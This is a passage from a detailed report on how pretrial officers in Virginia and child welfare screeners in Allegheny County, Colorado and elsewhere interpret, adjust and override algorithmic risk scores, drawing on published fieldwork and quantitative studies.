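Drug abuse is harder to define. One officer looked for counselling, drug convictions or a failed test under supervision. Another, in a different jurisdiction, relied entirely on conversation, and pointed out that "a while" might mean two or three years to her and three days to an addict. The 2021 manual defines drug abuse more strictly than the version Riley quotes. It requires persistent and chronic use, excludes alcohol and marijuana, and counts more than one drug conviction, rather than any conviction, as an indication. But past drug treatment can still be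 enough for a "yes", however long ago it took place. A man who finished treatment 15 years ago could get two points from one officer and none from another.

These readings affect some groups more than others. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) examined the records of 1,990 defendants in Prince William County from 2016 to 2019. Officers had recorded 35 per cent of black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants as unemployed, and 44 and 34 per cent respectively as having a history of drug abuse. The gaps may reflect real differences in people's lives, differences in how officers asked and judged, or both. The records contain only the answers, so they cannot be used to separate these explanations.

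### Trying out the answers

One officer described deliberately changing answers when a defendant was on the border between release and detention. The officer would go back to the questions about work and drugs and "play with it and change it to see where it falls". Usually the recommendation stayed the same. When it changed, the officer would sometimes "give it to them if I think it is legitimate".

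The software makes it easy for officers to change their answers to get the result they want. When an officer presses "Calculate Risk", the risk level appears immediately and the recommendation appears on the next screen, before the officer has produced a report. Adjusting the answers would be harder if officers had to commit to them before seeing the result.

This is the clearest description of strategic data entry in the court fieldwork, but the officer is not inventing facts. If the warehouse worker's hours varied between 15 and 25 a week, an honest officer could defend either answer. It also makes sense to check an answer more carefully when a person's freedom depends on it. But the officer now chooses between defensible answers by looking at how each would affect the score. The tool gives a point for unemployment because unemployed defendants failed more often in past cases, and that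 link weakens if officers record defendants as employed because they want them released.

State guidance allows officers to correct a score but not to make this kind of choice. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) requires the answers to describe the defendant's circumstances at the time of arrest, and it allows officers to rescore after making a recommendation only if there was a factual error.

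Riley writes that many pretrial workers acknowledged doing things they understood would change the tool's inputs or outputs. She doesn't say how many, and this officer is the only one she quotes about testing the answers. The state's records could show how common such interventions are. If officers often moved borderline defendants towards release, unusually many people facing gun charges would have exactly four points, and unusually few would have five.

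### Overrides and the 15 per cent limit

An officer who disagrees with a recommendation can also contradict it openly. After the matrix result appears, the officer enters a separate staff recommendation, which can be "release", "detain" or "no recommendation". If the two differ, the officer has to type a reason. Under the 2018 guidance, a supervisor should also approve each override. When asked for uniform criteria, the department had replied that officers should decide case by case.

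The department requires each agency to follow the matrix at least 85 per cent of the time, which leaves 15 per cent for overrides. Because the limit applies to the agency as a whole, an individual officer can go well over 15 per cent. If four officers handle 100 cases each, and one overrides 40 recommendations while the others override five apiece, the agency has 55 overrides in 400 cases, just under 14 per cent. One officer told Riley that he had used overrides so freely that the state questioned him about it. Nobody punished him, but he understood that officials reviewed his rate "from time to time". A colleague in a neighbouring jurisdiction thought officers should never override the tool, because it worked best when they used it exactly as intended.

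The limit requires slightly more compliance than officers showed in an evaluation published in 2015. Rose reports that officers with the matrix followed its recommendation 80 per cent of the time. They were 2.3 times more likely to recommend release at a first court appearance than officers in groups without it. The matrix therefore seems to have changed officers' recommendations, even though they didn't always follow it.

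Officers who want to stay within the limit can instead use a comment box meant for "mitigating" or "aggravating" considerations, facts that make the defendant look less or more risky than the score suggests. An officer can leave the official recommendation at "release" and list several reasons for concern. The judge then reads a warning, but the software records agreement with the matrix and the agency's rate doesn't change. Riley describes these comments as a way round the 15 per cent rule.

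Yet the manual invites these comments, and some give a judge useful information. One of its sample comments points out that a defendant's criminal history dates from 20 years ago. Another describes a defendant who has no history of drug abuse but a long history of alcohol abuse. The scoring rules tell officers to disregard alcohol, so this comment adds information the tool leaves out. An officer could write the same comment to inform the judge or to defeat the recommendation.

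Where there was no formal override policy, staff found other ways to influence judges. In one jurisdiction, the head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and built a good relationship with them. She also arranged for the case papers to include narratives written by her supervisors. The person who described this to Riley objected that the narratives had no basis in science or best practice.

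It is hard to tell how much any of this changed judges' decisions. In the Prince William records that Hochstedler Webb and colleagues studied, the tool's recommendation was to detain 13 per cent of defendants, but the court detained 52 per cent. Even if officers had used the whole 15 per cent allowance to turn "release" into "detain", they would have recommended detention for only about 28 per cent. Written comments may have persuaded judges in some of the remaining cases, but much of the gap probably came from the judges' own decisions.

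### Why officers intervened

The tool estimates only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, but some officers also considered the defendant's own safety. Several believed that people with drug addictions were safer in jail than at home. One described a daily heroin user with no home, job, friends or family, and asked what she was supposed to do with such a person. If she let them out, she said, "You're just gonna end up right back here or dead."

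She was worried about a real risk that the score does not measure. But under the Code of Virginia's *Pretrial Services Act*, the agencies' purpose is to help judges assess public safety and appearance in court. The Act mentions risk to the defendant as a ground for seeking the arrest of someone who has broken release conditions, which is a different situation from a first bail hearing. Her reasoning also leads to jailing people because they are poor and ill. Another officer might recommend release with drug counselling on the same facts.

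Other officers thought the tool lacked context. One gave the example of a person with no record who is charged with arson. The tool recommends release, but the officer would add a plan and involve the local Community Services Board, a public mental health agency, because nobody knew anything about the person. The tool correctly treats a clean record as evidence of lower risk, but first-time defendants accused of arson are unusual, and a formula built from thousands of ordinary cases may predict their risk poorly. Riley accepts that officers' judgement can help in such cases.

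Officers also thought about how a release would look. One never recommended bond for people charged with sexual offences against children, "based just on the optics of the charge", though these defendants often had no criminal record. Another feared that a man accused of rape might attack someone else after the agency had recommended his release. This officer preferred to recommend detention and leave the decision to the court: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me."

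The bail judges Esthappan interviewed had the same fear, but they make the final decision. An officer can recommend detention at no personal risk and expect the judge to correct any excess of caution, but the judge might not. To release the man, the judge now has to go against a pretrial officer as well as risk criticism in the newspapers. The judge may also take the officer's recommendation as a professional assessment of danger when it was partly self-protection. This caution can keep a man in jail even if neither official thinks he is especially likely to offend.

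One agency protected its staff without changing the recommendation by printing a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation was automatically generated and did not reflect the opinion of anyone at the agency. It added the disclaimer after "uncomfortable" encounters in which prosecutors seemed to blame officers personally, most often over domestic violence or sexual offences against children. This is more honest than an override made for appearances, because the judge still sees what the tool produced, but the judge also learns that the agency does not stand behind its own report.

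Staff in other offices shared this unease. In its 2018 guidance, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services answered staff who were reluctant to follow release recommendations in cases where state law then presumed detention. The staff had asked for standard wording to show the court that they knew about the presumption. The department had none and advised agencies to agree on a statement with local officials.

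### Four dimensions of an override

Riley calls all these practices overrides, including changes to the answers. She distinguishes them along four dimensions. Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the practice. Traceability is whether it leaves a record, and whether that record identifies the officer. Observability is who can see it happen, such as the judge or the public. Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. A formal override differs greatly on these dimensions from what the officer did in trying out different answers.

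| Dimension | Formal override | Trying out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | High: state and local policies cover it | Low: no policy provides for it |
| Traceability | High: the file holds the officer's name and reason | Low: the file holds the final answer but not the reason for choosing it |
| Observability | The judge can see it; the public usually cannot | Neither the judge nor the public can see it |
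| Enforceability | It breaks a rule if the agency exceeds its limit or ignores its own policy | A false answer breaks a rule; a debatable one may not |

Even a formal override is hard for the public to see, because the Code of Virginia makes pretrial reports confidential and requires courts to seal them on receipt. Criminal justice agencies and the defendant's lawyer can ask for a copy, but a journalist or researcher needs a court order. When officers try out different answers, that is even less visible, which fits Brayne and Christin's claim that predictive tools move discretion out of sight.

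The classification also shows a weakness in the 15 per cent limit, which restricts the most visible practice but not the least visible. An officer who has used up the agency's allowance can still adjust the score by reconsidering how many hours a defendant works. A stricter limit might therefore improve compliance figures while making the scores less reliable.

Riley points out that her dimensions leave out motive and direction. Direction matters a great deal to the defendant, since an adjustment can make the recommendation harsher or more lenient. Most of the officers who explained their formal overrides to her were recommending something harsher than the tool did, while the officer who tried out answers seems to have been looking for a reason to recommend release. Fear of blame could explain this pattern, because an officer who wants to be lenient has good reason not to sign a written justification.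 A handful of quotations cannot establish the pattern, but if it holds, an audit that checked only formal overrides would miss the lenient adjustments.

### Would central scoring help?

Kentucky has separated the people who calculate the score from the people who deal with the defendant. APPR's *Bringing Pretrial Assessment to Rural Areas* describes the process. When police arrest someone, the charging papers go into an electronic queue, which sorts cases by priority. One of 54 specialists, working under four coordinators, checks the person's criminal history and completes the Public Safety Assessment, which needs no interview. A Kentucky official who helps run the system credits the arrangement with better accuracy and accountability but gives no figures.

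The design appears to address several of Virginia's problems. Jail staff cannot block the score, nobody has to decide whether 25 hours counts as a job, and the officer who meets the defendant has no answers to adjust. It is also easier to train 54 people to read a rule the same way than to train 35 separate agencies.

But somebody still has to interpret the records, for example by deciding which local crimes the Public Safety Assessment should count as violent. The manager of a rural pretrial agency in another state told Riley that counties there entered data however made most sense to them, so comparing their scores was like comparing "apples to oranges". Kentucky's central staff can settle such questions once for the whole state, which is a reason to centralise the work as well as drop the interview.

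The larger difficulty is that, after the scoring, an officer who cannot change the score can still choose which facts about a defendant to stress. Kentucky's officers still interview defendants and, when a case needs a judge, present it by phone. According to Darcy (2026), in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, a presentation by a state court official, they also prepare information for later hearings to suit each judge's preferences. Riley notes that the state's supreme court has them report on a defendant's finances, past conduct and drug or alcohol use.

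In Kentucky, officers no longer have the chance to persuade a judge in one group of cases. Since 2017, they have had to release low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours without calling a judge. This works because the charges are minor, and few states would accept it for the gun and rape cases that worried Virginia's officers. Riley adds that central control means closer surveillance of staff and less room for judgement in unusual cases, and that it cannot remove disparities that come from the risk factors or from judges.

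Virginia has begun replacing its older risk assessment tool with the Public Safety Assessment. Three agencies had switched by April 2024 and now assess nearly everyone eligible, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025). The department expects the rest of the state to follow by the end of 2028. The older tool still accounted for about 36,700 of 42,270 investigations in the 2025 fiscal year. In April 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026) replaced officers' duty to interview defendants with a duty to conduct a risk assessment, and made interviews optional.

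Under the new system, the warehouse worker's hours will not affect his score. But local agencies will still do the work, and the new matrix only suggests conditions for people the judge has already decided to release. It does not recommend release or detention. That should spare officers the blame for an automated "release", but it also takes away a recommendation that a defence lawyer could have quoted. State law still requires officers to give the court a report with recommendations, and without a release recommendation from the matrix, a judge may pay more attention to what the officer has written.

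## Call screeners and the family screening score in Allegheny County

Virginia's pretrial officers could change a score because they supplied some of the answers. Call screeners in Allegheny County have fewer chances to do this because the Allegheny Family Screening Tool takes most of its data directly from county records, but they can still disagree with the score. Researchers have interviewed screeners about these disagreements, observed some of them, and analysed tens of thousands of screening decisions, including some made while a software fault was displaying the wrong scores.

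### Three versions of the tool

The tool matters for only some hotline calls. The county must investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). It can choose whether to investigate reports of a more general risk of harm, such as a parent's drug use or a child who keeps missing school.

The first version of the screening score went into use in August 2016 and relied on two statistical models. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county closed the report. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Each model placed children on a 20-point scale, where 20 meant the riskiest 5%. The screener saw only the highest score in the report. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*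 (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a report on two children, one with scores of 1 and 15 and the other with 10 and 3, for which the screener would see 15.

The software labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child in it scored 18 or more on the foster care model, but a supervisor could still close the report by documenting a reason. In the first two years, the label applied to more than a quarter of the children whose reports the county was free to close.

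Published override rates vary. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors closed the reports of 21 per cent of flagged children. An earlier study put overrides at about a quarter, and the county's own evaluation implies 39 per cent. The studies cover different periods, and counting children can give a different rate from counting reports. Cheng and colleagues also used recalculated scores, so some of the flags they counted may never have been shown to staff.

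The second version of the tool dates from December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). It dropped public assistance records and added birth records and broad categories of allegation, which workers had asked for. It also introduced the low-risk label. Later versions stopped predicting repeat reports, because people can call again for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect, and predicted only court-ordered removal. A third version was in use by July 2019, according to the department. The county's web page still describes the tool as part of its screening process.

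### Nine screeners and four supervisors

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks observed call screeners for *Automating Inequality* (2018), her book on how such technology affects poor people. She found that workers who had used the tool for a while could often predict its scores. She also worried that, to save money, the county might one day let the tool make decisions by itself. The county's leaders replied that they never use it to fully automate decisions.

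Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied the same office in more detail in July 2021, spending about 37.5 hours there over two visits within two weeks. They observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, sitting beside workers who were taking calls and reviewing reports and asking them to think aloud. The interviews that followed lasted about 47 minutes each.

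The researchers observed 32 phone calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. The study has much stronger evidence of what workers thought about the score than of how they used it. Cheng and colleagues, an overlapping team, drew on the same visits for their interviews, so the two papers aren't independent accounts of the office.

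### Guessing what drives the score

Most of the workers had used the tool for years but knew little about how it worked. One screener asked a researcher to explain it. The county had withheld the details because it feared that workers who knew them would manipulate the entries to get the score they wanted.

Screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. After looking up a family's records, they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be", as one put it, and then run the tool to see who was right. They discussed surprising scores across their desks. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records affected the score.

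Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' theories with the tool's published documentation.

| What workers believed | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children raise the score | Largely correct |
| More people in the report raise the score | True of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower it |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The tool stopped using these records in 2018 |
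| The current allegation makes little or no difference | Its broad category has counted since 2018 |

One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran an old truancy case with new allegations of drug use and neglect and saw it rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing seemed to have changed. Another worker compared using the tool to "religious faith".

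These mistakes matter because workers used their theories to decide when a score was wrong. A supervisor who thinks a family scores 19 because it receives benefits may dismiss the score for a reason that no longer applies. But the belief about benefits isn't entirely mistaken, because poor families may also rely on public mental health services, whose records the tool uses.

The Allegheny workers who ran the tool twice mostly wanted to understand the score, unlike the Virginia officer who tried out different answers. But one worker described a mild form of strategic data entry, saying they didn't want "to go super crazy on allegations" if the allegation type would push the score up unfairly. The allegation type was one of the few entries that screeners could interpret for themselves. Keeping the formula secret may have done little to prevent strategic data entry, because workers can experiment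 to learn which entries raise the score.

### Why workers discounted the score

Screeners often knew something about a call that the databases did not contain. When separated parents are fighting over custody, for example, each may report the other repeatedly. Every report can raise the score, and one screener said the tool would eventually recommend an investigation whatever the latest call was about. In another case, a child's father had contributed to a high score, but the workers overrode it because the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child.

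What workers knew about a case could also make them stricter than the score suggested. They sent an investigator to one family with a low score because the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool had not taken into account. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener decide to override a low-risk label because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed medicine and someone had made a similar report before.

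Workers also doubted the value of old records. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, one worker said that a prison term served ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Kawakami and colleagues saw a screener disregard a parent's criminal history because the last ten years were clean and the parent seemed to have started a new life. That is a sensible reading of one file, but old convictions could still be associated with higher risk across thousands of families. The researchers did not test how often workers were right to ignore old convictions.

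The deepest disagreement was about what the score is for. Screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager who was missing school and whose score was high because of the family's past contact with various services. The supervisor did not think truancy put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk.

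In 2018 a deputy director of the department attributed screeners' focus on the immediate allegation partly to a lack of trust, saying that it took time for them to believe the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that some workers objected to considering long-term risk at all, while others accepted that it mattered but did not know how to combine it with an urgent decision. The county has a reasonable argument for making screeners consider long-term risk, because a call about something minor may be its only chance to notice a family with serious problems. But the prediction also depends on what the agency does. One screener pointed out that an investigation makes removal more likely, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children".

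Even so, all four supervisors and some screeners said the score helped when they were unsure, and one screener tended to follow it when in a hurry. A high score could settle a doubtful case, but scores between about 10 and 14 were little help, and workers generally ignored them, as Judge Williams did in Esthappan's study.

### Monthly meetings about overrides

Workers knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the high-risk label. "Someone's watching," one supervisor said. Workers didn't know whether there was an acceptable rate, but in some months they sensed that they were overriding the label too often. Virginia's pretrial agencies, by contrast, knew that their limit on overrides was 15 per cent.

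Some screeners and supervisors admitted they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. One described helping a screener who saw no safety concern in a report but asked whether the high-risk label meant it had to go to an investigator. Nobody wanted to be accused of not using the tool. Workers also had to write an explanation when they overrode the label. They found this tedious and suspected that no one used the explanations.

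When workers did get an answer to their feedback, it was often an explanation of why the score was right. One complained that "the input does not feel like a two-way street". Several had stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less often. They still distrusted it, but some of their resistance had worn off before the researchers arrived because agreeing had become easier than arguing.

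Pressure also came from the caseworkers who had to visit the families. They complained about unnecessary investigations, which supervisors found hard to explain because caseworkers never see the score. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched this screener plan to close a report, see a high score and recommend an investigation instead, saying, "I have to recommend it." The score was not high enough to trigger the automatic label. This is only one case, but it shows why researchers should not rely on interviews alone.

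In its 2024 review of the research, the county accepted that some workers felt pressured and thought it ignored their feedback. It promised a training module on how the tool works and guidance on which kinds of override tend to improve or weaken decisions. This guidance could help, but workers who already think someone is watching them may read it as another warning.

### Screening with and without human judgement

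Cheng and colleagues used county data to examine what would have happened if the county had chosen which families to investigate by score alone. They compared a hypothetical rule, under which the county would automatically investigate every report with a score of 15 or more and close the rest, with what workers using the first version of the tool did between August 2016 and May 2018.

Just before the paper came out, county staff told the researchers that their data had errors in how it identified individual children, and recommended a new file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the new data, which reduced the number of records from 51,750 to 35,697. The table uses the corrected figures, and its last two rows are calculated from the counts in the same analysis.

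| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Automatic rule, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Automatic rule, 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Automatic rule, foster care score of 18 or more | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

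Workers using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the automatic rule would have. The rule would have sent about 59 per cent of black and white children combined for investigation, compared with 47 per cent under the workers. The smaller gap does not depend on this difference, because the strictest cut-off in the table would have sent only 27 per cent for investigation and still produced a wider gap than the workers did.

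However, the gap was almost the same before the tool arrived. Workers' decisions produced a smaller disparity than full automation would have, though the county says it never intended to automate them. The figures are a good argument against full automation, but they don't show that black families were treated more equally than before.

Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, the last two of whom were on the team that developed the tool, reached a more favourable conclusion. According to the county's review, they compared screening before and after the tool was introduced, using reports it did not affect as a control, and estimated that the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This result is compatible with the corrected figures, because workers with a score might do better than either workers or a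 score alone. But it covers a longer period and concerns the highest-risk reports, while the overall gap in the corrected figures hardly changed.

Workers gave Cheng and colleagues several reasons why their decisions differed from the automatic rule's. Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with public services, the courts or the child welfare agency itself. Since black families have more such contact on average, giving it less weight would narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race. One supervisor called the result "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did consider race, because they thought people were quicker to report black families.

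These explanations are plausible, but the workers gave them in 2021 for decisions made between 2016 and 2018 with a version of the tool that the county had since replaced. The researchers also had no direct measure of how much each reason contributed. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a gap in investigation rates does not prove unfair treatment, because one group of children may face greater need or danger.

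The corrected data reversed another result. In the original paper, the automatic rule was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. In the new analysis, the workers were right for 50.4 per cent and the rule for 48.4 per cent, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

They had counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. That standard is hard to apply fairly, because an investigation can itself lead to removal. It also means judging workers on outcomes that many of them were not trying to predict.

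### Decisions made with faulty scores

For about the first 16 months, the tool displayed some wrong scores because some database queries returned zero when they should have found records. For example, a hypothetical family with four earlier reports might be scored as if it had none. The screener would see a score that was too low, but anyone who opened the family's file could still find the four reports.

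In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to test whether workers could recognise a bad score. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers saw. Most errors were small. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when it showed the wrong score, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

This is stronger evidence than an interview, because the workers were making real decisions and did not know that researchers would later check those decisions against corrected scores. It also suggests that workers did not simply ignore the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screening decisions changed markedly after the county introduced it, and the county's review describes those decisions as closer to the predicted risk of removal than before.

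But the test compares workers' decisions with the tool's own corrected output, so it cannot show that those decisions were right for the children. When workers departed from the displayed score, they ended up closer to what the tool would have recommended with complete data. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that the tool relies too much on old records. They may have objected to the weight the tool gave those records in particular cases while still taking them seriously in most.

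The protection may also have weakened since then. The fault occurred in the tool's early days, and workers later told Kawakami and colleagues that they had become less likely to disagree with the tool. Staff turnover could have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Lingwei Cheng and Alex Chouldechova report that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. Newer workers might therefore be less likely to notice a fault in the score.

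Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers were far more likely than junior colleagues to order an investigation when both saw the same score.

### Does disagreement help families?

When a supervisor overrides a high score and closes a report, the family avoids an investigation that may be frightening and could end with the child being removed from the home. But the decision can also leave a child in danger or keep the family from getting help it wants. A lower investigation rate or a smaller racial gap therefore doesn't show that families are better off, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether children were later hurt.

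Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado (n = 4,681). Teams of about five social workers reviewed the reports, and for a random selection they could consult a score from 1 to 20. They did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions. Children for whom the score was available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same overall share of families in both groups.

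The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimated that a rule based on the score alone would have done worse than workers who had the score and could depart from it.

The Larimer trial is the best evidence that discretion can help families, but it supports using the tool as well as disagreeing with it, since a team that refused to look at the score would have lost any benefit it brought. The comparison with an automatic rule is also an estimate, because letting the algorithm make the decisions was not legally or practically possible. The results may not carry over to Allegheny, where some scores set a default decision and managers monitor overrides, because workers in Larimer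 could choose whether to consult the tool and kept full control.

The evidence on race is weaker still, because black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. Teams with the tool investigated fewer low-scoring black children, with no detectable increase in harm.

### Scores in a team discussion

In Allegheny, one screener and one supervisor are officially responsible for each report, although workers often ask colleagues for advice. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) describes a different arrangement in two county agencies, where supervisors looked up the score during a team meeting. The team compared the score with the details of the report and the family's history, then made a group decision that might not agree with the score.

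The researchers conducted 26 interviews and seven observations, and later discussed their findings in focus groups with 39 workers, supervisors, leaders, developers and evaluators. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as a source of extra information and accountability. But practitioners had some of the same complaints as Allegheny's screeners. They did not fully understand the score, and it often seemed unrelated to the report or to what the law required them to decide. Some also found it hard to use in a group.

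Workers who disagree with a score have more protection when they decide as a team. In Allegheny, a supervisor who overrides the high-risk label has to explain the decision in writing and may worry about the next monthly meeting. In the agencies that Farley and colleagues studied, disagreeing with the score was one of the normal outcomes of a team discussion. A team can also make a score easy to dismiss, especially if its members have already agreed on what to do.

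In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score, and those teams were supposed to look at it only after an initial discussion and decision. Workers usually welcomed a score that matched their view. "If your decision is supported," one said, "you're good." When the score didn't match, they tended to explain what was wrong with the tool, and they found middling scores useless. Like Allegheny's screeners, they played guessing games about the score.

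The score changed only two decisions. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse until it saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, it proposed a joint investigation to the colleagues handling that case. Across the reports, higher scores were not associated with more investigations.

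Some of this may reflect the timing. The workers consulted the score when the procedure required it, but by then they had usually decided, so it could do little except confirm the decision or start an argument. The tool was also new, the workers knew that researchers were recording them, and the study covers one county. Still, Eiermann and colleagues found no sign that the workers opposed the tool on principle or saw it as a threat to their authority, as the legal professionals in Brayne and Christin's study did.

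## Child protection workers who complete the risk form after deciding

The Douglas County experiment required teams to make a first decision before seeing a score. Many workers who use Structured Decision Making follow the same order on their own. They decide what should happen to a family, then complete the risk form with the rest of the paperwork. Because they answer the form's questions themselves, they can change a score they disagree with.

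The Children's Research Center, an American research group, developed the Structured Decision Making forms. According to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, Oregon chose them to replace an algorithm that was inspired by Allegheny's and had led a US senator to raise concerns about racial bias.

### A different form for each decision

Agencies use a separate form at each stage of a case. A hotline worker completes one to decide whether to accept a report and how quickly someone must respond. After meeting the family, an investigator completes a safety assessment, which covers immediate danger. The risk assessment estimates how likely the parents are to abuse or neglect a child in future. Workers use other forms to assess the family's strengths and needs, and to decide whether a child in foster care can go home.

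Los Angeles County DCFS's *Submission and Approval of Structured Decision Making (SDM) Tools* (2022) tells staff to complete the hotline forms before the end of the shift and the safety assessment within two business days of the first meeting. The risk assessment can come much later. In one state that the sociologist Emily Bosk studied, investigators had 30 days after confirming abuse or neglect to complete it. A risk form completed well after the other forms therefore doesn't show that the worker broke a rule or had already decided what to do.

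*All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015) describes that state's risk form, which has one scale for neglect and one for abuse. The higher total determines whether the family's risk is low, moderate, high or intensive. The simplified neglect scale below uses the form's real points for the number of children, mental health and domestic violence. The other points, the family and the cut-offs are invented.

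| Question | Points if yes | This family |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier neglect complaint? | 1 | 1 |
| More than three children at home? | 1 | 1 |
| Parent has a mental health problem? | 1 | 1 |
| More than one incident of domestic violence? | 2 | 2 |
| Parent currently has a drug or alcohol problem? | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 or 6 |

Suppose the family scores 3 on the abuse scale, so the neglect total counts. Suppose also that a total of 3 to 5 means moderate risk and 6 to 8 means high risk. The mother has recently finished drug treatment and is doing well. One worker, whom Bosk calls William, said that he would answer "no" to the drug question for a parent like this, but that some of his colleagues would answer "yes".

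If the investigator has confirmed neglect, a score of 5 means the family needs help from community services. With a score of 6, the child protection agency must supervise the family, and the mother's name goes on a central registry that bars her from jobs with children.

A worker in this state could raise the risk level by giving a written reason and getting a supervisor's approval. Some facts, such as a sibling's death from abuse or a serious deliberate injury to a child under two, automatically raised it to intensive, and the agency then had to ask a court to remove the child. Nobody could officially lower the level, but a worker who thought this mother's 6 was too high could go back and answer "no" to the drug question.

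### "Just another form to fill in"

The Australian state of Queensland adopted Structured Decision Making after a 2004 inquiry by its Crime and Misconduct Commission, which a minister cited in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 632* (2010). *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), by Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys, is an ethnographic study of how the state's child protection workers used four Structured Decision Making forms, from the first report to the end of the investigation. Gillingham and Humphreys found that workers did not use the forms as the designers intended.

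In a separate article on the Queensland research, Gillingham examines the family risk evaluation, the state's version of the risk form. Workers did not use it to help them decide, and called it "just another form to fill in". As a result, it failed to direct help to the children who most needed it.

Gillingham and Humphreys also found that the forms tended to undermine the development of workers' expertise. In the subtitle of a later article, *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners*, Gillingham asked whether agencies were "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". Even if workers don't use the forms to decide, the forms may damage their judgement because new staff spend time learning to complete them that they could have spent learning from families and experienced colleagues. To test this, researchers would need to compare new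 workers in similar offices with and without the forms.

Queensland workers were still completing the risk form years after the fieldwork. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* covers 17,851 children for whom they completed it in 2018. Branco reports in *Queensland Child Safety Department Ditches 'Racially Biased' Screening Tool* (9News) that the state later dropped the form after preliminary research comparing its accuracy for Indigenous and other children. A later version of Queensland Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making* policy keeps the safety and strengths-and-needs forms, which staff must use "in conjunction with professional judgement".

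### Workers who fit the answers to the decision

Bosk's American fieldwork gives a more detailed account of how workers complete the forms. She interviewed 66 people in two unnamed states, 35 in State A and 31 in State B, and observed workers making decisions in State B for a month. The interviews lasted one to three hours. Bosk first asked workers to describe a recent case, a difficult case and a case they felt sure about. She then asked about the forms, if they had not already come up, and went through them for those cases. All the participants had volunteered to take part.

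State A's law required workers to use Structured Decision Making. Once an investigator had confirmed abuse or neglect, the risk score largely determined how serious the agency considered the case, how closely it supervised the family and whether the parent went on the registry.

Even so, 11 of the 35 workers in State A decided first and then answered the questions to match. A worker whom Bosk calls Matt described the forms as "just blockades". He began his report with the category he had chosen, then checked what risk level the software had produced. The two almost always agreed. When they didn't, he would "go back and fix it", either by reconsidering an answer on the risk form or by changing the category. Another worker, Jennifer, left even the safety assessment until the end of the investigation, although she knew it was due at the start.

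These workers usually changed a score by reinterpreting a question, without inventing facts. For example, a worker named Jackie described a mother whose former husband had beaten her many times but whose current partner did not abuse her. Jackie thought she could defend either answer to a question about domestic violence. She said that workers most often adjusted answers when a parent might end up on the registry.

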